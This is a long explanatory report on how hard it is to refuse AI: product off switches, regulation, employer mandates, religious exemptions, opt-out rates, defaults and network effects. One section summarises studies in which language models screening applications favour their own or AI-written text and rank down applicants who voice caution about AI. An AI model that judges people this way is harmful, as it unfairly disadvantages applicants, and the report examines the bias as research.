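The table compares five widely used products. The Firefox row describes the browser since February 2026. The other rows describe 2025 versions, which the companies may have changed since.

| Product | Can the user turn the AI off? | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Yes, all of Firefox's own generative AI, including future features | 3 |
| iPhone (Apple Intelligence) | Yes, though older features such as autocorrect remain | 3, plus a confirmation |
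| Microsoft Word, home subscription | Yes, but only in that program on that computer | 5, plus a restart |
| Google Search | No, but a "Web" filter hides the AI summary | 1 or 2 for every search |
| WhatsApp | No, but the user can mute the assistant or delete its chat | No off switch |

Firefox users can turn off the browser's AI features with one switch under "AI Controls" in the settings, according to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*. The switch hides the features, stops the browser from advertising them and blocks any that Mozilla adds later. Users who want only the translation tool can turn that back on. Microsoft's Edge had nothing equivalent when Mozilla introduced the switch, according to Pureinfotech's *Firefox makes turning off AI easy, something Edge doesn’t yet*.

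Even this switch does not affect websites, search engines or extensions that use another company's AI, so a Firefox user who has blocked everything can still see an AI summary when she searches with Google. She can avoid the summary by choosing Google's "Web" filter, but she has to do this for every search unless she knows how to make the browser apply it automatically.

Switching AI off can also mean losing other features. In 2025, the Gmail setting that turned off AI writing suggestions also stopped Gmail from sorting promotional emails into their own tab, so people could not keep the sorting without the suggestions.

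### Regulators and AI that people cannot remove

WhatsApp has no setting that removes its assistant, Meta AI. Webwise, an Irish internet safety site, found no way to hide or disable it, and Pathak's *How to mute Meta AI in WhatsApp, Instagram, and Facebook* offers only ways to silence it. WhatsApp has a setting that stops people from sending a chat's messages to the assistant, but EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that users must turn it on for each chat and that by default anyone in the chat can turn it off.

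Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into Meta in July 2025. Its *A576* announcement said that Meta, which dominates messaging, might be "imposing" its AI assistant on WhatsApp users by pre-installing it. Meta replied that it was giving Italians "the choice to use AI in a place they already know". PC Gamer's *If you'd like to see Meta's AI gunk purged from WhatsApp* objected that users have no choice if they can't switch the feature off.

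The case then turned to a change in Meta's terms meant to keep rival chatbots off WhatsApp. In December the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while the investigation continued. The order helps users who prefer another company's chatbot, but not those who want no chatbot. Competition law protects people who refuse AI only indirectly, because it is mainly about whether rivals can compete.

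Consumer law may help people refuse AI in software they already use. When Microsoft added Copilot to its home subscriptions, it raised the price of the personal plan by 43% and the family plan by 30%, according to Beignon and colleagues. Australia's consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Customers could have kept the old product at the old price through a "Classic" plan without Copilot, but they saw this option only after they started to cancel. Microsoft apologised the month after the lawsuit and offered refunds.

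### When the employer requires AI

Employees who know how to turn off AI in their work software may not be allowed to. No survey seems to show how many workers have to use AI. Built In, a technology jobs site, reports that more than 80% of executives require or encourage it, but that figure doesn't separate the two. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 32% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a week (up from 26% in late 2025) and 16% used it daily. Most employees therefore probably face no strict requirement to use AI, or one that nobody enforces.

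Some companies now consider AI use when they evaluate employees. In 2025 Microsoft told employees that using AI was "no longer optional" and asked managers to consider it in performance reviews. Tobi Lütke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify, also made it part of reviews that year and required teams that wanted more resources to show why AI could not do the work. Conductor, a New York marketing software company, rates its 250 employees' AI use on a scale from "role model" to "does not demonstrate", according to *How Managers Weigh Employee AI Use in Performance Reviews* (Sweeney, 2026). The consulting firm Accenture was warning senior staff to use AI or miss promotion, according to a February 2026 headline on Fortune's *performance reviews* page.

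The people who make these rules tend to find AI more useful than those who must follow them. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that in organisations that provided AI, 67% of leaders used it frequently, compared with 46% of employees who didn't manage anyone. Gallup attributes part of the gap to leaders doing more of the writing and planning that chatbots can help with.

An employer can also make AI hard to refuse without requiring it. Noella Williams, a social media coordinator who objects to AI's effect on the environment, told Bekele that her job involved writing about 15 posts a day. Her employer only encouraged her to use ChatGPT, but she said she could not have kept up without it.

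### Meeting the quota without using the tool

A Chinese medical-device company took a stricter approach. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to study about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff who had access to an internal chatbot. In the first month, 14.8% of them tried it. The company then required everyone to make 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short got a warning the first time, and those who fell short again were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

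Another 31.2% of staff used the chatbot for the first time in the following month, and 9.1% the month after. That brought the total to about 55%, so it seems nearly half the staff had still not used it after two months of compulsion. Of those who had, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. The researchers classified 31% of queries as repeated, personal or off-task, and queries surged just before the monthly deadline.

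Some of these people may have objected to AI and others may have been busy, but the records don't show which. An employee could satisfy the rule by pasting in the same question repeatedly. That let people refuse AI in practice, but it wasted their time and misled the company about how useful they found it.

After three months, headquarters halved the quota. Local branches introduced the change at different times, so the researchers could compare them. The lower quota reduced queries by about 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up around 90% of the decline. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the roughly 500 salespeople in the data. Branches were not randomly assigned, so other factors may have contributed to the increase, although sales had followed similar trends before the change. The result gives employers a business reason to relax such quotas.

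Cost has led some employers to limit AI use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were doing so by June 2026, and that Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard that ranked staff by how much AI they used. SHRM, the Society for Human Resource Management, reports that Accenture later asked employees to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails. Spending caps make it easier for employees to use less AI, but those who want to use none still need their manager's agreement.

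### What protects a worker who refuses

Employment in the United States is usually "at will", so an employer can generally dismiss someone for refusing to use a tool. British employees have more protection against unfair dismissal, but they must normally follow reasonable instructions, and a tribunal would probably think it reasonable to ask them to use ordinary office software.

A contract can override this, but few workers can negotiate such a term on their own, though unions sometimes can. In 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, the Writers Guild of America won a rule that film and television companies could not require its members to use AI software for writing. But only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. In Germany, a company's elected works council, which represents its employees, must agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.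 The council could block a system like the Chinese company's query count, though not necessarily an instruction to use AI.

Disability law helps people who cannot use a tool, but it does not cover a preference to avoid one. A blind employee whose screen reader does not work with the company's chatbot could ask for an adjustment under the Americans with Disabilities Act. But her employer could give her an accessible chatbot instead of excusing her from using one.

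Religious accommodation is the route that has produced exemptions from AI. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires American employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless doing so causes undue hardship. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Groff v. DeJoy*, employers have had to show "substantial increased costs" to refuse. Resentment from colleagues does not count as undue hardship, according to the *Religious Accommodations Brown Bag Outline* (2026) from OCWR, the office that administers workplace law for Congress.

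Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, obtained an exemption in May 2026. She now writes and reviews her code by hand and, according to Futurism, says she finished her tasks as fast as a colleague who used AI. David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, followed in September. He argued that generative AI conflicted with his humanist belief in people's responsibility for their own decisions. The process took about a month, according to Mollman (2026), in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*

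Nobody had required Durman to use AI. He asked for an exemption in case the university made it compulsory, so granting it required very little change from his employer. The exemption covers only his own use, so he may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through sites that use it. Nugent (2026), in *The right to not use AI at work*, adds that both employers agreed to the requests, so neither case sets a legal precedent.

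A court has, however, ruled on a similar objection. In 2015 a federal jury awarded more than half a million dollars in a case against a coal company that had refused to excuse an evangelical Christian from a biometric hand scanner, which he believed would leave him with the "mark of the beast". The company had already let two workers with injured hands type in a number instead, so it was hard for the company to argue that another exception would be a burden. The same reasoning could apply to AI. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports advice that a jury may consider whether the employer has let people avoid AI for non-religious reasons.

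People whose objections are purely ethical have a weaker claim. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, says the law can protect sincere moral beliefs. But according to Religion Clause's *7th Circuit* (2026), a federal appeals court held in February 2026 that moral objections without a religious basis are not protected. Durman's humanism is a comprehensive outlook he has held for about 30 years, whereas an employee who worries only about the electricity chatbots use might lose. She might do better in Britain, where a tribunal ruled in 2009 that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify for protection. Even there, an employer can still defend a proportionate rule.

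Exemptions may also become harder to get as more of a job involves AI. Michael Steinberg, a lawyer who advises employers, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) that an accommodation that is reasonable today may not be in a year. The University of Kentucky has said it may review accommodations as technology and duties change. If it later expects each administrator to use AI to check three times as many grant applications, excusing Durman will cost far more than it does now.

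## When people can opt out, how many do, and what does that show?

Mozilla added an off switch for Firefox's AI after many users demanded it. By June 2026, four months later, 1% of users had used it and another 3% had turned off some of the features, according to The Next Web's *Firefox's AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, said having the choice mattered more than the percentage who used it.

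The take-up rate of an opt-out is the share of eligible people who use it. For AI it is usually very low, which may be because people are content with the AI or because they want to avoid it but don't manage to.

### The measured rates

England's national data opt-out lets patients stop the National Health Service (NHS) from using their confidential records for most research and planning. It is not specific to AI, but it is a useful comparison because it has a longer record than any AI opt-out. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* gives its take-up as 5.62% at the end of May 2026.

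| Choice | Share who declined | What happens to people who do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Face scan for US citizens flying abroad | About 0.28% | The airport scans them |
| AI scribe at Kaiser Permanente | Under 0.5% | The scribe probably records them |
| Firefox's AI switch | 1%, plus 3% in part | The AI stays on |
| Cameras and sensors in hospital rooms | 1.9% | The monitoring stays off |
| Comparator: England's national data opt-out | 5.62% | The NHS may use their records |

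Even the Firefox figure, the clearest of these, does not measure how many users object to AI. The browser's sidebar chatbots stay off until someone activates them, according to Dataconomy, so a user who dislikes chatbots may see no reason to use the switch. The switch also blocks page translation and automatic descriptions of images in PDFs (Help Net Security, *Firefox to let users manage and block AI features*), which the user may want to keep.

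There seem to be no public figures on how many people use some widely available opt-outs. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not depend on profiling, and the European Commission says that TikTok, Facebook and Instagram do so. But *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Commission was looking for a contractor to find out, among other things, how often people switch to that feed. That suggests the Commission did not know.

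Neither Meta nor the Irish regulator that supervises it seems to have published how many Europeans objected to AI training on their posts. Meta would have that number, since people object through its form.

Counts of requests under Article 22 of the GDPR would not fill the gap. People ask for human intervention after a program has decided, usually because they dislike the result. Someone who never wanted the program involved but got her loan has no reason to ask, and someone who doesn't know a program was used can't. Complaints to data protection authorities leave out the same people.

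### Why one rate fits opposite stories

A simple formula shows why a low rate is so hard to interpret:

take-up = share who know × share who find the route usable × share who want it

Suppose 26% of a landlord's applicants know that they can avoid his scoring program, 50% find the opt-out process usable and 20% want to avoid the program. Then 0.26 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.026, or 2.6%, opt out. One in five applicants wanted to avoid the program, but the landlord might conclude that 97.4% were happy with it. Another landlord, with a prominent notice and an easy form, might also have 2.6% opt out because 90% know they can, 90% find the process usable and only 3.2% want to.

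The multiplication assumes that the three shares are unrelated, which is unlikely because people who dislike AI probably look harder for a way to opt out. If the first landlord's objectors are twice as likely to know about the route as his average applicant, 52% of them know and take-up doubles to 5.2%. That is still only about a quarter of the people who wanted to opt out.

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. In mid-2024, only 14.1% knew that they could opt out of having their data used for training, and 76.5% were unsure. So no more than about 14% could have deliberately opted out then, however many wanted to. Awareness may have risen since.

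OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out of having their data used for training, while Google and Meta offered no clear way to do so, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025).

People can also protect themselves without opting out. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 51% of the people who used chatbots at work either entered no sensitive information or always edited it out. A company that counts only opt-outs would list them all as having accepted its terms.

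### Asking everyone to choose

If an organisation makes everyone choose before going further, nobody has to find out about the opt-out or search for it, so take-up should be close to the share who want out. Only 1.9% of patients refused the hospital cameras when the hospital asked, while 22% of the Philippine job applicants who chose their interviewer wanted a person. Patients may care less about cameras than people who need a job care about their interviewer, or they may find it harder to refuse the people treating them.

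*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tested a chatbot with a visible privacy panel. Four participants opted out of sharing their conversations for training, and five kept the default, which was to share. Nine people are far too few to give a percentage, but their reasons suggest how people decide. One said, "I would opt out of this", then read the explanation and kept sharing. Another did not mind sharing because they had already used the panel to remove the important details.

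In the New York survey about AI scribes, a fuller explanation had the opposite effect and made patients much less willing to agree. The share of people who "want" an opt-out therefore depends partly on what they have just read, and an active choice measures that share only for the wording the organisation used.

### Publicity: England in 2021

On 12 May 2021 the British government launched a plan to gather patients' GP records in England into a central database. Campaigners urged people to opt out before a deadline of 23 June. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1,339,862 new national opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June. The opt-out rate rose from 2.77% to 4.97% in that month and reached 5.39% by November. Among people in their forties it more than doubled, from 2.89% to 6.04%.

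Before May, over 97% of patients had not opted out, which a company misreading the formula would have taken to mean that they were content. More than a million of them then opted out within weeks, once campaigners told them how and the government set a date. This is good evidence that many people had been unaware of the option or had not got round to using it. But the plan also gave patients something new to object to, so the share who wanted to opt out probably rose as well.

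England had a second opt-out, which stops confidential data from leaving the GP practice for purposes other than care, and this was the one that mattered for the new database. medConfidential, a medical privacy campaign group, says in its briefing *GPDOO numbers* (2026) that the NHS clearly signposted the national opt-out but not this one. The group says use of the national opt-out more than doubled, while use of the other rose by about a quarter, from 2.59% to 3.3%. Its starting figures seem to date from 2016, so the contrast in 2021 was probably smaller. Even so, people with the same worry used the opt-out they had heard of much more than the one that would have helped.

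Opting out has also become more work. Until 2018, a family could record both opt-outs on one form. Since then, patients have had to give the GP a paper form for one and go online for the other, with a separate postal form for children under 13.

Probably for reasons like these, many people believe they have opted out when they haven't. In Understanding Patient Data's survey of 1,279 British adults in May 2026, 27% thought they had opted out, nearly five times the real rate. Some may have used the GP opt-out instead, and some may have misremembered. Of those who said they had opted out, 42% supported using patient data to improve digital tools, compared with 35% of everyone asked. The organisation concludes that opt-outs "do not neatly track opposition", but most of these people had probably not opted out, so the finding is mainly about people who think they have.

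The same survey allows a rough estimate with the formula. Since 36% did not know they could opt out and 21% were unsure, about 43% presumably knew. If everyone who knew found the route usable, a take-up of 5.62% means that about 13% wanted to opt out. medConfidential cites polling in which nearly 50% said they would opt out after hearing the system described. If that is the true share, only about a quarter of the people who knew about the route could use it. The data fit either explanation, or anything in between.

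Opting out doesn't always work either. medConfidential says that a research project begun in 2023 fed GP records collected for pandemic use into an AI model. The GP opt-out applied to that collection, but the national one did not. If the group is right, the records of patients who had used only the national opt-out, the one the NHS advertised, would still have gone into the model.

### Changing the default

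Website owners provide the largest test of defaults. An owner who objects to AI training can add a line to robots.txt, a file of instructions for the programs that collect web pages. EU copyright law lets companies mine pages they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has objected in a machine-readable form.

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million working websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that objected to AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. He then compared each site's file with the templates that hosting companies and shop platforms use, to work out who had written the objection.

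Platforms and hosting companies had set 78% of the Czech objections and 71% of the Slovak ones by default. Nearly all of these came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops, which objects to AI training on behalf of its customers unless they change the setting. In the other three countries, defaults accounted for only 15% to 20% of objections, and the most common source was a file found on only one site.

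The Slovak share also depends on the list of sites. Lawenda took his lists from Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI companies train on, and sites that block its crawler rarely appear there. When he instead drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, 4.30% of the working sites objected, compared with 2.94% on the list. Defaults had set only 30% of those objections. So platforms probably did not set most of the objections across Slovakia, and the Czech figure may be too high for the same reason.

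The effect of the default itself is much clearer:

- Among shops on IdoSell, a Polish platform that blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant objects, 95.2% carried the block.
- Among Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops on Shoptet, between 60% and 67% carried the default objection.
- Among sites that use Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages, between 0.32% and 2.09% had switched on its ready-made block.
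- Among working sites built with Squarespace, 0.19% had switched on a similar setting.

The platforms' customers differ, but not enough to explain a gap this wide. If most owners had firm views about AI training, they would change the setting to match and the default would hardly matter. Many owners evidently have no strong view or have never seen the setting. A default setting is therefore poor evidence of what the owner wants, whether the platform objects on a shop's behalf or, like Squarespace, leaves a site with no objection.

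More visited sites object at 3.6 to 13 times the rate of other sites in the same country. Their owners may have staff who know about robots.txt, and they may have more valuable pages to protect. Lawenda points out that small sites may want to stay visible in AI search.

People also ignore settings that have nothing to do with refusal. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use break reminders if they had to turn them on, according to KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a report from a technology policy institute at Georgetown University. Court papers cited by KGI show that 0.33% of teenage Snapchat users had joined Family Center, the app's main tool for parents. That doesn't necessarily mean parents have no interest in what their children do on Snapchat. By comparison, 1% for Firefox's switch looks fairly ordinary for a setting that people have to find themselves.

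AI companies choose their defaults with some care. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company trains on business customers' data only if they opt in, while individuals have to opt out. Anthropic trained on people's chats only if they had opted in, then announced a switch to opt-out in August 2025. The switch suggests that Anthropic expected more people to share their chats under the new default.

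A default that favours refusal can also backfire. Do Not Track was a browser setting that asked websites not to follow a person from site to site. When Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the request by default, advertisers objected that Microsoft had made the choice, and their trade body told members they could ignore the request. Colorado now bars pre-installed browsers from sending Do Not Track's modern successor by default, so that the signal reflects the user's own choice (Zimmeck, 2026, *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings*).

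Zimmeck disagrees with that rule. He argues that someone who buys a product advertised as private has already chosen privacy, and that making her switch on the protection she paid for adds pointless work. That is persuasive for people who bought the product for its privacy, but a company that receives the signal can't tell them apart from people who bought it for another reason, such as its camera.

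### What people say and what they do

People are much more likely to say in surveys that they oppose a use of AI than to opt out of it. In a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany commissioned by noyb (2025), almost 75% had heard of Meta's plan to train AI on personal data, and only 7% wanted it to use theirs. Most American parents polled in February 2026 also wanted children to need permission to use chatbots.

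In January 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo held an online vote in which about 90% chose "no AI". Anyone could vote, and TechSpot reports that DuckDuckGo had no practical way to separate its own users from other voters. People with strong feelings about AI were surely the most likely to vote. DuckDuckGo then set up one web address with AI features and one without, and the number of people who use each would be a much better measure than the vote.

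One interpretation is that people object but something stops them from opting out. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta had made the non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram hard to find, and that it switched users back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections. The judges said this led to "choice fatigue". *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that auditors Meta hired under the law the court applied had called the option "directly and easily accessible", and criticises such audits for overlooking what users experience.

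Users of other services make similar complaints. In comments collected by *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), one person wrote that their privacy settings "revert back after every major update". Another said a platform required screenshots proving that its AI held their personal information before letting them opt out. These comments show that the obstacles exist, but not how many people face them.

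The other interpretation is that people object when a pollster asks but accept AI in practice. Disapproving in a survey takes no effort, and someone can "not want" Meta to use a post without minding enough to fill in a form. The opt-out process isn't always bad, either. The Cologne court that allowed Meta's AI training found that an average user could object easily and that six weeks' notice was enough, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). The DPC, Ireland's data protection regulator, says Meta notified all users in both 2024 and 2025 and made the form easier to use.

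The technology writer Anil Dash supports an off switch for Firefox's AI but thought only "a tiny percentage of people" wanted one (Dash, 2025). So far 1% have used it, which fits his guess.

The recent behaviour of English patients fits this second interpretation better. A third of respondents to Understanding Patient Data's survey recalled news stories about the NHS and Palantir, an American data company, and 41% of that group, or about 13% of all adults, said the stories made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out. Yet take-up of the national opt-out was about 5.6% in March 2025 and 5.62% in May 2026. Unlike the 2021 campaign, these stories came without a deadline, which may be why so few people acted.

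The second interpretation seems stronger where AI is easy to ignore. A Firefox user may dislike a summary button but ignore it for years without bothering to remove it. The first is stronger where people cannot see the AI or the opt-out, as with chatbot training and feeds that reset themselves. In both cases, surveys probably overstate how many people would refuse AI, and opt-out rates probably understate it.

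Meta could run a much better test with data it already has. After the Amsterdam ruling, it had to let Dutch users find the non-profiled feed easily and keep it once they chose it. Fabbri reports that Meta made the change in January 2026, but that about 4% of users did not get it until at least mid-March because of what Meta called technical problems. Belgians kept the old design throughout. If Dutch use of the non-profiled feed rose sharply while Belgian use did not, the old design had been keeping people from using it. If both stayed low, most users were content with the profiled feed or did not care enough to leave it.

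## Why does refusing get harder as others adopt AI and come to think it inevitable?

Refusing AI gets harder as others adopt it when the person refusing shares a service with them or competes against them. If she wants a person to handle her insurance claim, every customer who moves to a chatbot leaves fewer people to share the cost of the human claims handlers. If she wants to write her own job applications, every rival who uses AI can change how an employer judges her letter. She loses nothing, however, by switching off the AI in her own browser while her neighbours leave theirs on. If she also expects nearly everyone to adopt AI in the end, she may see little point in holding out, even if she would rather nobody had it.

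### What a human route costs when few people use it

Suppose an insurer spends £1,000,000 a year on a claims phone line staffed by people. With 100,000 callers, the line costs £10 a caller. If 95,000 of them move to an AI agent, the same line costs £200 for each of the 5,000 who stay, and the insurer will probably close it or charge for it.

In practice the insurer would also lay off some of the staff. Half its spending might be on things it needs however few people ring, such as the phone system, training and supervisors, and the other half might be £5 a caller. The cost per caller would then rise from £10 to £105, which is a smaller increase but still tenfold.

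An insurer can't always keep a human-staffed line open by charging for it. Suppose the line costs £1,000,000 a year regardless of use, and the people who prefer a human value it at amounts spread evenly from nothing to £100 a year. If there are 100,000 of them, a fee of about £11 covers the cost. If there are 30,000, the fee that raises the most is £50, which half of them will pay, and it brings in only £750,000. The insurer then closes the line, although those 30,000 people together valued it at £1.5 million. In this example, no single fee covers the cost once fewer than 40,000 people prefer a human, and at that point they still value the line at about twice its cost.

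Letters in Denmark also became more expensive to send as people sent fewer of them. In 2014 Denmark required most residents to receive government mail digitally. The number of letters fell from about 1.4 billion in 2000 to 110 million in 2024, and the price of posting one rose to 29 kroner, nearly €4. PostNord, the national postal company, delivered its last letter on 30 December 2025. A private firm still carries letters, so Danes who avoid email can still use the post, but they depend on a company that could also decide letters are no longer worth delivering.

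As others switch to AI, shorter queues for a human may help refusers at first, but only until the provider cuts staff. The remaining staff may also get out of practice, as Polish doctors may have done with colonoscopies. An organisation can also lose the ability to work the old way, as Lower Merion's administrators said their schools had.

### When software judges what people wrote

A jobseeker can write her own applications without needing anyone to provide an alternative to AI. But she competes with people who use it, and a program may be the first to read everyone's applications.

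Several experiments suggest that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, choose AI-written text more often than people do. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) took descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, had models write new descriptions from the same facts, and asked models which product they would recommend. They did the same with the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and with 250 film plots. Models picked GPT-4's versions for 89% of products, while human judges picked them for 36%. The gap was smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%).

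The comparison with people is rough because there were only 13 human judges, all research assistants. Critics also questioned the human texts. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) answers that these were real sellers' descriptions and published abstracts, which are typically written by experts. It says people will probably pay for a good AI model to avoid being marked down for not having one, and calls this a "gate tax".

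Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested the same thing on job applications. They collected 2,245 CVs written before chatbots were common and had several models rewrite the opening summary, leaving the rest unchanged. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original. After adjusting for writing quality, the researchers found that GPT-4o preferred its own version by 82 percentage points, choosing it about 91 times in 100. The other large models preferred theirs by at least 67 points. Three models picked their own summaries even when human readers had preferred the originals.

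Applicants could benefit without having a model write the whole summary. Most models still favoured human-written summaries that they had only polished, though often less strongly than summaries they had written themselves.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues gave models pools of ten CVs, half with summaries written by people and half with summaries written by the model itself, and asked for four finalists. Across 24 occupations, applicants with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields like sales and accounting. Employers can reduce a model's preference for its own writing with simple changes. Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote the text cut the preference from 82 points to 61 for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama, Meta's model. Having two much smaller models vote alongside the main one cut it to 30 or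 below for all three models tested.

The models in these experiments are now old, and in the main test they saw only the summaries. Results are rather different when newer models can also see the applicant's record. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write 5,500 cover letters and nine of them score the applications from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letters, those written by the most favoured model gained 0.45 points on average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. Strong candidates beat moderate ones by 2.25 points on their CVs alone, so qualifications mattered much more than the choice of writing tool. In the worst pairing of tools, that choice still pushed about two of 25 strong candidates behind weaker ones.

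That study shows a disadvantage for people who refuse AI only in part. The two lowest-ranked models were small ones that run on an applicant's own laptop. Someone might choose one if she wanted help with her letter but did not want to send her career history to an AI company. AI wrote every letter, so the study does not show what someone loses by writing her own.

An applicant who explains her caution about AI may do worse still. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 566 real CVs and rewrote only the personal statement, in four versions. One expressed trust in AI, one mentioned using it without comment, one did not mention it, and one stressed checking its work and keeping decisions with people. All seven models tested preferred each of the other versions to the cautious one. GPT-4o chose the trusting version over the cautious one about nine times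 in ten.

Saying nothing about AI was safer, but all seven models still tended to prefer a CV that mentioned AI to one that didn't, even for jobs such as cooking. The software draws an adverse inference from silence, and the applicant would never learn of it. Mao and colleagues found that the effect was limited compared with that of real differences in qualifications, so it probably matters most when candidates are otherwise closely matched.

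### What AI did to the cover letter

Human readers have changed too. The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and workers apply with a price and a short letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses data on 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 jobs between January 2021 and July 2024, including how long most workers spent on each application. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each letter was tailored to the job.

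Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a cover letter tailored one standard deviation better than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, on jobs that typically paid about $100. Workers who wrote better-tailored letters had usually spent longer on them, and those who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The letters helped employers judge applicants because tailoring one took effort that able workers found worthwhile. Economists call this a costly signal.

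In April 2023 the site added a button that wrote the letter. By 2024 the same improvement in a letter was worth about $15, and a tailored letter no longer predicted a good result. Among letters written with the button, applicants had spent less time on the better-tailored ones. The number of applicants per job had also roughly doubled, from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the earlier market without the letters to isolate the effect of losing this signal. In this simulation, the most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often, the least able fifth got hired 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Real employers, however, can look for other evidence.

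Employers seem to have given less weight to tailored letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied the same button over eight months of 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare them with the rest. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, while the link between a reply and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%.

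Tailoring also lost value in letters written without the AI button, because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. A worker who kept writing her own letters as carefully as before found that they counted for less because other workers were using the button. This hardly mattered if she had years of good reviews, but it did if she was new to the site, because her letter had been her best chance of standing out.

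The effect of refusing AI therefore depends on whether a program or a person reads the application. A program may rank an applicant lower for writing without AI. An employer who has stopped trusting cover letters will neither penalize her for hers nor give her credit for it.

In a theoretical paper, *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) shows that when AI makes it easier for weak applicants to imitate strong ones, strong applicants may have to produce much more to stand out, and the extra work can outweigh the time AI saves them. Evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, gives them another way to show their ability. In another theoretical paper, *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) find that the more applicants differ in their skill at polishing applications, the closer the best hiring rule comes to using only credentials and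 work history. They propose admitting the best-qualified directly and letting some others qualify through materials they prepare themselves, such as a cover letter or take-home assignment.

A supervised work trial would suit many people who refuse AI, since nobody in the room would be using it. But it costs an employer far more than reading a cover letter, so applicants for a $100 coding job are unlikely to be offered one.

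### How expectations can decide the outcome

Some tools become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. For example, an AI system that shares notes and schedules between colleagues is of little use if only one person has it. A simple model shows why this makes people's expectations about adoption important.

Suppose refusing AI is worth 10 to each person and adopting it is worth 4 + 12n, where n is the share of people who adopt. Each person then does better by refusing if less than half the group adopts, and by adopting if more than half does. If 40% adopt, adopting is worth 8.8, so those who tried it have a reason to stop. If 60% adopt, it is worth 11.2, so the rest have a reason to join. The group will end up with either nobody or everybody using AI, because even an equal split would tip if one person changed her mind.

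If everyone has to choose at the same time, each person has to guess what the others will do. If they all expect 70% to adopt, adopting looks worth 12.4, so they all adopt. If they all expect 30%, it looks worth 7.6 and nobody does, even though the tool is the same. A confident prediction that AI is inevitable can therefore come true because it persuades enough people that enough others believe it.

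In this version, the prediction leaves everyone better off, because they all end up with 16 instead of 10. But a small change to the numbers would leave them worse off. Suppose adopting is worth only 4 + 4n, and refusing is worth 10 − 8n because other people's adoption also harms those who refuse, as it harmed the newcomer on Freelancer.com.

| Share who adopt | Useful network: adopting | Useful network: refusing | Trap: adopting | Trap: refusing |
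|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 25% | 7 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 100% | 16 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

In both cases the tipping point is 50% and the gap between adopting and refusing is the same at every level of adoption, so people would make the same choices. In the trap, though, they end up with 8 each when they could have had 10, and anyone who refuses alone gets 2. Someone who saw only that everyone had adopted AI and that nobody wanted to go back to refusing alone could not tell which case it was.

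Expectations do not always matter. If a tool were worth 12 to someone who used it alone, people would adopt it whatever they expected others to do. People also differ in how much they value refusing, and in the useful network someone who valued it at 20 would refuse even if everyone else adopted. Talk of inevitability most influences people who are nearly indifferent between adopting and refusing a tool whose value depends on other users.

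### Does believing AI inevitable change what people do?

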